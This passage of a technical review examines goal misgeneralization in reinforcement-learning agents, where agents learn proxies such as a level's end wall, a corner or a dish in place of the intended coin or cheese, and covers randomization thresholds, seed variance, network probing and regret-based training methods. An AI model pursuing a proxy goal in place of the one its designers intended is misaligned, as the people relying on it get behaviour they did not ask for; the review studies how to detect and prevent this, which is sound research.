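But the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues trained with a 5×5 block did go for more distant cheese in most mazes. In its training, the cheese was somewhere in the block in every level, not just in 1% of them, and many of the mazes were small enough for the block to cover completely. Neither group tried combinations between these two experiments, such as a 5×5 block in 30% of levels.

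### Making the proxy more or less visible

The agents in Cheese on a Dish normally get six identical channels for the dish and one for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested 1, 3, 6, 12 and 24 dish channels at fractions of 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1%, with three training runs for each combination.

With one dish channel, ordinary training was fairly robust even at the small fractions. Additional channels made agents much more likely to follow the dish.

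A simplified network shows why copies of the same information could matter. Suppose its first layer multiplies each channel by a weight and adds up the results. In ordinary levels the cheese and the dish are on the same square, so all their channels are identical, and each training update changes all their weights by the same amount. If there are D dish channels and each weight has grown by w, the network's response is w to the cheese alone and D × w to the dish alone. The cheese therefore contributes

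1 / (1 + D)

of the response to the two together. This is a half with one dish channel, a seventh with six and a twenty-fifth with 24. The more channels the dish has, the larger the imbalance that the rare levels must reverse.

The same calculation suggests that some of the robustness in the result for one channel may be indifference between the cheese and the dish. An agent that responds equally to both and goes to whichever is closer gets the cheese about half the time, without having learned anything from the rare levels. The test at α = 0 would show how much of the robustness comes from this, because those agents never see the two objects apart in training.

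If "fairly robust" at 0.03% counts as success, going from six channels to one lowered the threshold by a factor of 30 or more. The rewards, mazes and training length were the same, so the published figure of about 1% depends heavily on using six channels. With 24 channels the threshold is probably higher than 1%, but the experiment did not include larger fractions.

### Chance differences between training runs

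When two goals earn the same reward in training, chance can determine which one an agent learns. The best evidence comes from a maze experiment with colors and shapes. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89% of the time, in 102 cases where the line was not in the way. (When Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe this experiment as the model for Cheese on a Dish, they have the two shapes the other way round.)

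Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this preference by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes. They noticed a flaw in the original setup. Shrinking the picture from 512×512 pixels to 64×64 before the agent receives it made the lines invisible about half the time, but the gems only about a fifth of the time. An agent might have gone to the gem because it couldn't see the line.

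They redrew the objects in pure colors that stayed visible, and used only 5×5 mazes without dead ends. A training run then took 40 minutes of computing instead of 40 hours, so they could repeat it 100 times. The runs differed only in the random seed, which sets both the network's initial weights and the training levels.

Most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, though several had no preference. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups navigated the maze well. Someone who trained only one agent and tested it on the green line could have concluded either that agents care about shape or that they care about color, depending on the agent.

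The researchers trace much of this to how computers store colors. An image has a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow appears in both the red and the green, so an agent can find the yellow line through either one during training. An agent that relies on the red channel can see a yellow gem but not a green line, while to one that relies on the green channel, a green line looks just as the yellow line did in training.

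To check this, they trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly. Their choices accounted for 56% of the variation in how strongly the agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line, so the color channel explains much of that variation but not all of it.

Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining fully capable.

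Other changes to the setup can reverse the usual preference for color over shape. Brown and Young found that shape mattered more. Their agents saw 128×128 images, with four times as many pixels as in the original experiment, and the objects were crosses, diamonds, plus signs and rings. They trained one agent for each of the 12 combinations of color and shape. A pattern across all 12 is harder to attribute to luck than a single agent's preference.

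### What this means for thresholds based on few runs

Suppose every training run at some fraction produces an agent that pursues the intended goal. This is weak evidence if there were only a few runs. If each run fails with probability p, then n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

| Training runs, all successful | Highest plausible failure probability |
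|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |

A method that fails more often than it works could therefore still produce three successful runs in Cheese on a Dish at 1%. A researcher would need about 350 runs to have an even chance of seeing an agent as unusual as the one in 512.

This calculation treats each fraction separately, which is too pessimistic when neighboring fractions give similar results. If agents do well at 1%, 3% and 10%, nine successful runs support the conclusion that 1% or a little more is enough. The color and shape agents are also an extreme case. They never trained on a level that separated the two features, so the rewards favored neither. By contrast, when Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the object always in its usual place, the agents consistently pursued the wrong goal across multiple runs.

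Chance probably matters most near the threshold, where the rare levels are barely common enough to change the agent's behavior. An average over runs can hide its effect. In Cheese in the Corner, where the best possible score is about 0.92, an average of 0.46 over eight runs could mean that every agent gets the cheese half the time, or that four agents always get it and four never do. The difference matters to a designer who trains only one agent, and reporting the share of runs that succeed alongside the average would show it.

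### What counts as success

Researchers can also get different thresholds from the same agents. One reason is that agents sometimes reach the object by accident. If an agent that ignores the object scores b and a perfect agent scores m, then an agent with score s goes for the object in roughly

(s − b) / (m − b)

of the levels. A score of 60% means very different things in different tests:

| Test | Accidental score, b | Highest score, m | Share of levels in which an agent scoring 60% goes for the object |
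|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin anywhere | 55.5% | 100% | 10% |
| Procgen maze, cheese anywhere | Up to 48% | 100% | 23% or more |
| Cheese in the Corner | About 10% | 92% | 61% |
| Choice between two objects in a 5×5 maze | 20% | 80% | 67% |

The CoinRun figure for b comes from Armstrong and colleagues' scripted runner. For the last row, Ramanauskas and Şimşek measured b by making one of the two objects invisible. The agent still stepped on the invisible one about 20% of the time on its way to the other, so they treat 80% as a full preference. Using a raw score of 60% as the cut-off in all four tests would make CoinRun appear to need much less randomization than it does.

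The threshold also depends on the chosen cut-off. In the theory's worst case, a 90% standard requires five times as large a fraction as a 50% standard, so two researchers with the same data could correctly report thresholds of 2% and 10%.

The wide spacing of the tested fractions also makes the thresholds uncertain. In the grid games, a reported threshold can be up to three times too high. Researchers could fit a smooth curve to the results of all the runs and estimate the fraction at which half the agents succeed, with a margin of error, instead of naming the first fraction that looks good enough.

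Finally, the average depends on where the test levels place the object. Suppose a mouse always gets cheese within eight squares of the corner, counting across plus down, and never gets cheese farther away. If we ignore walls, it succeeds on 45 of the 169 squares in a 13×13 grid, or 27%. If the test put the cheese only in the 7×7 block nearest the corner, it would succeed on 39 of 49 squares, or 80%, so by the lenient standard it would fail the first test but easily pass the second.

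The CoinRun tests of Shah and colleagues had a milder version of this problem, because an agent that runs to the end of the level gets any coin placed there. When the coin could be anywhere along the level, it had 11 possible positions, so about 9% of test levels had it in its usual spot at the end. When the coin could be only in the last 20% of the level, a third of test levels did.

### Which differences between the studies are confounded

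The gap between 2% in CoinRun and about 10% in Cheese in the Corner is the clearest example of a confounded comparison, because the two studies differ in several ways at once and nobody can tell which difference caused the gap. They use different games and different standards for success. The CoinRun agent sees a scrolling picture and plays a fixed set of levels repeatedly, while the Cheese in the Corner agent sees a complete map and constantly gets new levels.

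Both groups trained with PPO for 200 million steps, but Langosco and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0005 in CoinRun, ten times the rate that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in the grid games. The learning rate determines roughly how far each weight can move in one update, so the same number of steps may have produced much less learning in the grid games. Since longer training lowered the threshold in Cheese on a Dish, slower learning might have raised it in Cheese in the Corner.

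In CoinRun, PPO's limit on policy changes was also twice as loose as in the two cheese games, and the bonus for varied actions was nominally ten times as large, though the groups scaled their rewards differently, so the bonuses aren't strictly comparable. A larger bonus makes an agent try alternatives more often, which could help it discover that the reward comes from the object. Training agents in Cheese in the Corner with the CoinRun settings would show how much of the gap is due to the settings.

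The two successful results with goals placed randomly within a limited region, a strip in CoinRun and a block in the Procgen maze, are confounded too, because the agents also differed in learning method, memory and number of training levels.

Comparisons within the experiments of Abdel Sadek and colleagues are cleaner. Both cheese games used the same training settings, though they differ in the kind of proxy and in whether reaching it ends the episode, which happens with the dish but not the corner. The six dish channels cannot explain Cheese on a Dish's lower threshold, because using fewer would widen the gap between the two games' thresholds. Keys and Chests is harder to compare with either game because it used different training settings.

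The table lists all the sweeps, which are experiments that repeated the training with different amounts of randomization. Every entry in the last column depends on which amounts were tested and what counted as success.

| Game and study | Proxy | Learning method | What varied in training | Values tested | Training runs per setting | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | End of the level | PPO | Share of levels with the coin anywhere | 0, 2, 3, 6 and 11% in the 2021 version | Not stated | 2% or less by a lenient standard |
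| Procgen maze, Langosco and colleagues | Upper right corner | PPO | Block for the cheese in every level | 1×1 to 16×16 | Apparently 1 | 3×3 to 5×5 by a lenient standard; larger by a strict one |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | End of the level | V-MPO | Strip for the coin in every level | Several widths | 10 | Last 20% of the level was enough |
| Cheese in the Corner, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Top left corner | PPO | Share of levels with the cheese anywhere | 0, 0.001 to 10%, and 100% | 8 | About 10% |
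| Cheese in the Corner, limited placement, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Top left corner | PPO | Share of levels with the cheese in a block, and size of the block | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1%; 2×2 to 12×12 | 3 at 0.3%, otherwise 1 | Above 1% for every block |
| Cheese on a Dish, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Dish | PPO | Share of levels with the cheese and dish apart | 0, 0.001 to 10%, and 100% | 3 | About 1% |
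| Cheese on a Dish, longer training, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Dish | PPO | Same share, with up to 1,500 million steps | 0, 0.001 to 10%, and 100% | 3 | About 0.1% |
| Cheese on a Dish, different inputs, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Dish | PPO | Same share, and number of dish channels | 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1%; 1 to 24 channels | 3 | Possibly 0.03% or less with 1 channel; higher with more |
| Keys and Chests, Abdel Sadek and colleagues | Collecting keys | PPO | Share of levels with 10 keys and 3 chests | 0, 0.001 to 10%, and 100% | 5 | About 10% |

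## What does an agent learn when placements are only partly randomized?

Agents trained with some random placement, but not enough, often learn a mixture of goals. They go for the object in some levels and for its usual place in others, depending largely on the level's layout. The most closely studied case is the maze agent trained with the cheese inside a 5×5 corner block. The CoinRun agent trained with the coin always in the same place shows what a network learns without randomization.

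### The fixed-coin agent learned two proxies at once

Langosco and colleagues examined the policy and the critic of the fixed-coin agent separately. A visible coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates, which were much higher at the end of a level than anywhere else. They also calculated how strongly each part of the image influenced the estimates, and the end wall had at least as much influence as the coin.

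The critic had therefore learned to associate reward with the wall, but the policy had not learned to head for it. In the test with the permeable end wall, the critic's estimate in a typical episode peaked around step 35, when the character was just left of the wall, where the coin lies in training. The character always ran on through the wall. A policy that sought the highest estimates would have made it stop at the peak or come back.

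In training, the wall stops the character, so running right and running to the wall earn the same reward. The critic also has to predict how soon a reward will come, and the wall is a good sign that one is near, while the policy only has to pick the next move, and moving right is nearly always a good choice. After training, the critic doesn't influence the moves, so nothing corrects the mismatch between the critic and the policy.

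Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch between policy and critic could cause goal misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true values. So even if the critic responded to coins in an agent trained with partly random placement, that would not be enough to show that the agent goes for them. They describe these tests only for the fixed-coin agent. In an agent trained with 2% random placement, either the critic or the policy might lag behind the other.

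### An agent that asked for help too late

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a fixed-coin agent ask for help when it was unsure. Whenever it asked, an expert agent trained on levels with randomly placed coins chose the move. They tried five rules for deciding when the agent was unsure, all based on the scores its policy gave the possible moves. One rule called the expert when even the most probable move had an unusually low probability compared with the training levels. They ran each experiment on 1,000 levels.

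Expert help raised the score, but the agent asked for it mostly at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin, and rarely when it came across a coin in the middle of a level. The policy may have been unsure at the wall because training episodes ended when the character took the coin there, so it had never had to choose a move at the wall without a coin. Calling the expert at random moments worked significantly better than any of the five rules, presumably because the help came earlier.

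The rules might have failed because the network's internal features contained no information about the coin, or because the rules used those features poorly. To find out, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers directly on levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a controller chose whether the expert or the fixed-coin agent would move. The controller that received the game image chose the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when there was none. The controller that received only the fixed-coin agent's internal features chose the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one, and tended to do so near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

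The researchers conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin, but their evidence is indirect. Calling the expert near ledges worked very well, so the second controller had little need to find any faint coin signal. The features also apparently came from the network's next-to-last layer, and earlier layers may detect the coin without passing the information on. That would fit jbkjr and Langosco's finding that a network trained on ordinary CoinRun was sensitive to the coin in some way. A more direct test would be to train a simple classifier on each layer to tell whether a coin is on the screen.

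### When the 5×5 maze agent goes for the cheese

The maze agent trained on 5×5 blocks clearly responds to the cheese, since it reached it in 71.4% of the mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. But it could have been choosing at random, with the same odds in every maze. To test this, Mini and colleagues tried to predict the outcome from the three distances in their logistic regression.

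They fitted the regression to 80% of the mazes and checked its predictions on the rest, repeating this with ten random splits. They also left out each distance in turn:

| Distances used | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None (always predict "reaches the cheese") | 71.4% |
| All three | 82.4% |
| Without cheese to top right square | 75.9% |
| Without steps from decision square to cheese | 81.9% |
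| Without straight line from decision square to cheese | 81.7% |

Using all three distances reduced the share of wrong predictions from 28.6% to 17.6%, so the layout of the maze affects which way the mouse goes. The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. Leaving out either of the other two makes little difference, partly because they are so closely related that one can replace the other.

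The mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is larger. The number of steps should matter somewhat to any agent trained with discounted rewards. The straight-line distance should not matter once the number of steps is known, because the mouse can't walk through walls. Mini and colleagues take the effect of straight-line distance as a sign that the mouse is more likely to pursue cheese that is visually close.

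The effect of straight-line distance is less certain than the effect of steps. Across the 13 agents trained on blocks of size 3 to 15, the coefficient for steps was always negative. The coefficient for straight-line distance was negative for nine agents, zero for three and slightly positive for one. Visual closeness may therefore influence the 5×5 agent without influencing agents trained this way in general.

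Even a perfect understanding of the network would not allow perfect predictions, because the agent samples its moves from the policy's probabilities and the researchers ran it once in each maze. If the mouse has an 80% chance of turning toward the cheese at a decision square, the best possible prediction for that maze has a 20% chance of being wrong.

"Go to the corner" also only approximately describes what the mouse does when it ignores the cheese, because in some mazes it settles elsewhere on the right-hand side.

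### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network that track the cheese. About halfway through, the network produces 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers, called activations, that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. By moving the cheese and looking at the channels, the researchers found 11 that tracked its position. In channel 55, for example, positive activations appeared where the cheese was.

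To check that the network uses these channels, they replaced the channels' activations with ones from a different maze. If the 11 channels mainly carry the position of the cheese, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should make little difference. Across 200 mazes, these activations changed the most likely move at the decision square in 11% of cases, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed it in 40%. The channels therefore carry mostly the cheese's position, but the 11% suggests that they carry a little other information.

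The result was weaker when averaged over all open squares in 30 mazes. The replacement changed the move probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when its position was random. The researchers note that this average can't distinguish many tiny changes from large changes at a few important squares. In most mazes, the mouse has a real choice between the cheese and the corner at only a few squares.

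The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting a single activation in channel 55, out of 32,768 in that layer, to 5.5. The mouse then often went to the corresponding place in the maze and ignored the real cheese. Steering worked less well the farther the target was from the path to the top right corner.

The measure of steering was the typical per-step probability of moving along the direct path to the target. In 13×13 mazes, it was 0.647 after editing channel 55 and 0.695 after editing all 11 channels. Success over a whole path is much less likely, since a mouse with a probability of 0.695 at every step would make ten correct moves in a row less than 3% of the time. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

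Two further edits changed how strongly the cheese or the corner attracted the mouse. For the first, the researchers recorded the activations at the start of a maze with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference from the activations throughout the episode. In a test on 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese. In many mazes, it behaved just as if the cheese had been removed from the image. Adding the difference had no effect.

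For the second edit, the researchers altered a maze so that the mouse could get farther into the top right corner, and again recorded how the activations changed. Adding this difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Subtracting the cheese difference while adding the corner difference produced both effects at once.

This suggests that the cheese and the corner influence the mouse's moves through partly separate mechanisms, and that the network hasn't simply replaced "go to the corner" with "go to the cheese". Since the mouse still heads for the corner when it can't see any cheese, the corner may be its default destination, which the cheese overrides if the cheese's influence is strong enough.

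### Direction signals that stop pointing to the cheese

A later analysis of the same network looked at its last convolutional layer, just before the layers that choose the move. Several channels there act like direction signals. High activations in channel 121 go with moving up, and high activations in channel 73 with moving right. The analysis compared 25×25 mazes that had the cheese inside the 5×5 block with mazes that had it elsewhere. The mouse stood on the decision square, and the "right" signal was strong:

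| | Cheese inside the block | Cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse goes right | 98% | 98% |
| Right is the way to the cheese | 98% | 33% |

The final layers respond to the direction signals in the same way whether or not the cheese is inside the block. A strong "right" signal almost always shows the way to the cheese when the cheese is inside the block, but when the cheese is elsewhere, it shows the way to the corner about two times out of three. The failure therefore occurs at or before the point where the network computes these signals. The two cases aren't perfectly comparable, because the decision square tends to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is inside the block.

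Switching off channel 121, the "up" signal, showed that it affects the mouse's moves. In 1,000 mazes of size 15×15 with the cheese in the bottom right corner, the mouse found the cheese 40% of the time with the channel on and 52% of the time with it set to zero. These mazes favor the edit because the mouse starts at the bottom left, so going up is often a mistake. The same edit could do harm in mazes where the mouse needs to go up. The mouse also still failed in almost half of the mazes, so other parts of the network must send it the wrong way too.

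The analysis suggests that many such signals each push for a direction, and that the final layers add them up. If so, the mouse's choice at a decision square is a contest between two totals. A simple version is

log(p / (1 − p)) = (pull of the cheese) − (pull of the corner),

where p is the probability that the mouse goes for the cheese. If the cheese's pull exceeds the corner's by 1, then p is 73%. If it exceeds it by 2, p is 88%, and by 4, 98%.

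Brown and Young used the same kind of formula for their agents, with the difference between two objects' scores in place of the difference between the pulls. They successfully predicted which object an agent would choose more often, which supports the idea that an agent's goal can be a set of competing attractions. This supports the exact formula less strongly, because they did not check how close the predicted percentages were to the actual ones.

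The formula also helps explain why the maze agents trained on larger blocks rarely missed the cheese, even though its distance from the corner seemed to affect them about as much as it affected the 5×5 agent. If training on larger blocks adds a constant amount to the pull of the cheese, failures become rare everywhere, but distance has the same effect as before on the difference between the cheese's pull and the corner's. The corner still attracts such an agent as much as before, even though the agent appears to have switched to the cheese.

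### Which cheese positions an agent can handle

The maze games with mixed training levels show a similar pattern. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents from Cheese in the Corner on 122 levels with the same walls and starting square for the mouse. Each level had the cheese on a different open square, covering every one except the mouse's own. The researchers colored each square by the average return when the cheese was there.

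The heatmaps show that agents trained with larger randomized fractions did well with a greater share of the cheese positions. Some maps have what the researchers call blind spots, positions where the agent still did badly. The researchers describe these in general terms, for agents trained by several methods.

An average score doesn't show where in the maze an agent succeeds. An agent that gets the cheese in half of the test levels might succeed half the time wherever the cheese is, or every time in half of the positions and never in the others. Saying that it "pursues the cheese" would be misleading in either case, but the remedy differs. The second kind of agent is reliable for some cheese positions, and a designer could identify them by testing one position at a time.

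A high average success rate can hide blind spots. An agent that reaches the cheese in all but 6 of the 122 positions succeeds in 95% of them, which would pass a strict test of average performance, but it fails every time the cheese is on one of those six squares. Anyone who claims that an agent pursues the cheese should therefore state the range of positions, layouts and starting squares tested.

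Each heatmap comes from a single agent, the first of the eight training runs for that setting, so a difference between two neighboring fractions could be due to chance. The general trend is more reliable because it runs through many fractions. All the heatmaps also use the same wall layout and starting square, and the blind spots might be elsewhere in another layout.

Results for individual squares are based on little evidence when the agent does badly, because an agent that never reaches the cheese gets only four attempts with 512 steps per level. An agent that gets the cheese 30% of the time from some position would fail all four attempts with probability 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so some apparent blind spots may be positions where the agent succeeds fairly often.

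### A switch or a mixture?

The clearest evidence for switching comes from the open version of the same game, where Elliott and colleagues saw agents improve in stages. Their grid has only 14,520 possible combinations of mouse and cheese positions, so they could calculate an agent's exact performance at any point in training. But at least 40% of their training levels had randomly placed cheese, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents also switch quickly when such levels are rare.

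The corner-seeking policy in the second phase could also be mistaken for a mixture. The mouse passes through the cheese if it can on its way up and left, so it gets any cheese in the rectangle between itself and the top left corner. The policy's heatmap would show success in some places and failure in others, even though the policy follows one rule.

A heatmap that shows success at only some cheese positions can result from competition between the cheese and the corner as goals, or from a single rule that works only for those positions. Moving the mouse's starting square would help distinguish these explanations. If the agent collects only cheese above and to the left of its starting square, the area of success should grow and shrink with that region. If success depends on how close the cheese is to the corner, the area should stay roughly where it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used only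 one starting square, so their heatmaps can't distinguish the two explanations.

The evidence for a mixture is better for the 5×5 maze agent. The statistics include only mazes where the mouse has to leave the path to the corner to get the cheese, so a mouse that picks up cheese only on the way to the corner would score zero. This agent left the path in most of these mazes and stayed on it in many others. Edits to its network could strengthen one tendency or weaken the other.

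A mixture could also be left over from an earlier switch between goals. If the agent first learned to go to the corner and later learned to go for the cheese, training within the 5×5 block would do little to make it lose the first habit completely, because the two goals rarely conflict by much there. Brown and Young found a lasting attraction to the first object in their two-stage training, which would be a similar leftover.

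The network can also keep changing after the agent's behavior has settled. In every run by Elliott and colleagues, the estimated complexity of the policy gradually fell after the agent started going straight to the cheese, though its behavior hardly changed. They did not examine what the network was losing. It might have been the remains of the earlier corner-seeking policy, in which case longer training could make an agent more robust even after its scores stop improving. Repeating the channel edits on maze agents saved at different points in training would show whether the corner's influence on the agent weakens.

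## Can training find the rare placements and use them more often?

Ordinary training uses rare levels only as often as they come up, however badly the agent does in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that look for levels where the agent falls short and train on those more often. In Cheese in the Corner, when only 1% of levels had the cheese in a random place, ordinary training left agents seeking the corner, but all of these methods taught them to pursue the cheese. The best method worked even at 0.001%. However, all of the methods rely on estimates of how far the agent falls short, and one of them did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests when its estimate was poor.

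### A game between the agent and a level chooser

The idea comes from *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), which treats training as a game between the agent and a program that chooses its levels. The agent tries to maximize its return, and the program picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest. As the agent improves in those levels, its regret there falls and the program moves on to others. The ideal outcome is a minimax regret policy, whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible.

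To see why the chooser should use regret and not simply low return, take a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there. Suppose that any cheese it could reach is 20 steps away:

| Level | Best possible return | The mouse's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Cheese across the maze | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing levels for low return does not favor the second level over the third, although the mouse can learn nothing from the third. Choosing for high regret selects the second. Dennis and colleagues point out that a return-minimizing chooser is rewarded for producing mazes with unreachable goals.

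They also proved that minimax regret favors policies that succeed wherever success is possible, provided that such a policy exists and that all successes are worth about the same and much more than any failure. The cheese games meet this condition. Reaching the cheese within 128 steps gives a return between 0.88 and 1, and failing to reach it gives 0.

### Theorem 2 and its proof

Theorem 2 of Abdel Sadek and colleagues applies to any policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable. On the test levels, the average return of such a policy is within ε of the best possible. The proof takes three steps:

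1. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, because a policy that can observe the level can play every level as well as possible.
2. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels the chooser could pick.
3. The test levels are one such mixture, so the policy's average regret there is also at most ε.

This argument does not depend on α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. With ε = 0.02, the policy loses at most 0.02 on the test levels, while ordinary training with the same tolerance allows a policy that loses more than 0.8. The chooser could also pick a mixture of just one level, so the limit holds in every level and rules out blind spots.

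However, the same ε is much harder to reach in this game than in ordinary training. A mouse that ignores the cheese in one level out of a thousand has an average regret of about 0.001, but its worst-case regret is close to 1. The theorem describes a policy that has already reached a small ε in this game, and it does not guarantee that any training method will produce one.

The guarantee also assumes that the chooser can reach distinguishing levels. If the highest regret the chooser can find is up to η below the true maximum, the guarantee weakens from ε to ε + η. For example, if the chooser can only pick levels with the cheese in the corner, a mouse that seeks the corner has no regret on any of them, although its true worst-case regret is about 0.98. In that case η is about 0.98, and the guarantee is nearly useless.

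Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels. This is true in their games, but in practice a designer may write a reward rule for ordinary situations and get unusual ones wrong.

In games like CoinRun, where the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee is weaker still. Suppose the regret that even the best policy can't avoid is 0.3 in the hardest levels and zero in the test levels. A policy with a regret of 0.3 in the test levels can still be a minimax regret policy, because the chooser can't raise the regret above 0.3 by picking those levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) identifies the same difficulty. Once the agent has reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the chooser picks only levels where the agent can't improve. The fully visible grid games avoid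 this problem.

### Replaying the levels with the highest regret

In practice, the chooser can't search all possible levels. Prioritized level replay draws levels from the usual mixture and stores those where the agent did worst compared with what was possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a version from Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. It repeatedly does one of two things:

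- About two thirds of the time, the program draws 256 new levels, of which a share α is randomized. The agent plays them, but the network does not update. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level and keeps the 4,096 levels with the highest estimates so far in a store called the buffer.
- About one third of the time, the program picks 256 levels from the buffer. The agent plays them, the network updates, and the program revises its regret estimates for these levels.

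The program mostly picks the stored levels with the highest estimated regret, but it also gives some weight to levels whose estimates are oldest. An estimate can become outdated because the agent may have improved since it last played the level, and *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) describes the weight for age as a way to limit the resulting errors.

The agent learns nothing from the new levels because, as Jiang and colleagues proved, training on them too can pull it away from a minimax regret policy. If a share p of the training comes from the buffer and returns range from 0 to 1, the agent's worst-case regret at the game's equilibrium may be up to 2(1 − p) above the minimum. This bound is 0.2 when p = 0.9, but at p = 1/3 it is more than 1, the largest possible regret, so it guarantees nothing.

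### Editing levels to make more like them

*Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduces the other method, ACCEL, which adds level editing to prioritized level replay. After each training batch, the program makes a changed copy of every level in the batch. The agent plays the copies without learning from them, and the program adds those with high estimated regret to the buffer.

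In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues applied 12 small random edits to each copied level. In the cheese games, an edit added a wall, removed one or moved the mouse's starting square. No edit moved the cheese or the dish, and in Keys and Chests no edit changed the number of keys or chests. ACCEL could therefore make more versions of the distinguishing levels it had found, but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

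The number of steps the agent learned from was the same as in ordinary training. In 200 million such steps, the programs would draw roughly this many new randomized levels:

| Randomized fraction | Prioritized level replay | ACCEL, before editing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 31 | 16 |
| 0.01% | 310 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 3,100 | 1,600 |
| 1% | 31,000 | 16,000 |

ACCEL draws half as many levels because it spends the time on edited copies. If only 0.1% of levels are randomized, prioritized level replay would not find enough of them in the whole run to fill its buffer, but it can train repeatedly on the ones it finds.

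With either method, the agent also plays about 400 million steps that it does not learn from, so a run in the cheese games takes about 80 minutes instead of 40.

### Two ways to estimate regret

To calculate regret, the program needs both the agent's own return and the best possible return. It can measure the agent's return by letting the agent play, but the best possible return is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two ways of getting a value for it.

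The sampled estimate uses the highest return the agent has achieved in that level. It works in any game because it requires no knowledge of the rules. Jiang and colleagues had proposed a similar estimate, called MaxMC, which subtracts the critic's prediction instead of the agent's measured return.

The exact estimate uses a solver. In the cheese games, the solver finds the shortest path to the cheese and discounts the reward accordingly. In Keys and Chests, the solver compares all the orders in which a mouse could collect three keys and open three chests. With ten of one object and three of the other, there are

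720 × 6 × 5 = 21,600

of them: 720 ways to pick and order three of the ten objects, 6 ways to order the other three, and 5 ways to interleave keys and chests so that the mouse always has a key when it opens a chest. A designer could not write such a solver for most realistic tasks, so these results show what a very good regret estimate would make possible.

The sampled estimate can miss regret in the levels where an agent pursues a proxy. If the mouse has never reached the cheese in a level, its best return and its average return are both zero, so the estimated regret is also zero, as it would be if the cheese were walled off.

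Suppose a mouse that seeks the corner reaches randomly placed cheese by accident one time in ten. In a new level, it usually fails and spends the whole batch on one attempt. The sampled estimate is well above zero only if the mouse reaches the cheese, restarts in the same level and then fails, which happens about 0.1 × 0.9 = 9% of the time. The exact estimate is high in the 90% of levels where the mouse fails on its first attempt. The sampled estimate should do better early in training, when the mouse still moves almost at random and succeeds in a wider range of levels.

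Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues showed in *No Regrets* (2024) that the approximations of regret used in practice did not correlate with actual regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that MaxMC has been successful for choosing levels to replay but performed poorly as the target for a program that learns to design levels. The paper proposes a different approximation that did better in both uses.

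*PACE* (2026) replaces regret with a measure of how much training on a level changes the policy's parameters, on the grounds that a high-regret level may still be too hard for the agent to learn from. This measure might also miss the rare levels that matter here, because training on a level where the mouse never finds the cheese may change its policy very little.

### Agents learned the intended goal from far fewer random placements

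With one exception, in Keys and Chests, every combination of method and estimate used distinguishing levels more often than they occurred in the underlying mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues plot these shares, averaged over training, without giving numbers, but the thresholds allow a rough estimate of the increase. In Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training needed about 10% randomized levels, while every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. If only the share of distinguishing levels mattered, the methods must have raised it roughly tenfold.

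The share of distinguishing levels that the methods used fell with α, and most combinations had their own threshold below which agents pursued the proxy. Prioritized level replay with the sampled estimate was the least robust overall. ACCEL with the exact solver was the most robust, and prevented goal misgeneralization in all three games at every positive fraction tested, down to 0.001%.

In Cheese in the Corner, a run at 0.001% would draw only about 16 levels with randomly placed cheese. ACCEL's edits never moved the cheese, so the agent practiced with it in at most about 16 places outside the corner, yet it still learned to go for cheese elsewhere. Ordinary training at 1% included about 16,000 levels with randomly placed cheese, covering every part of the maze, and failed. Those agents had seen more than enough cheese positions, so they probably failed because their practice wasn't concentrated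 on the levels they got wrong.

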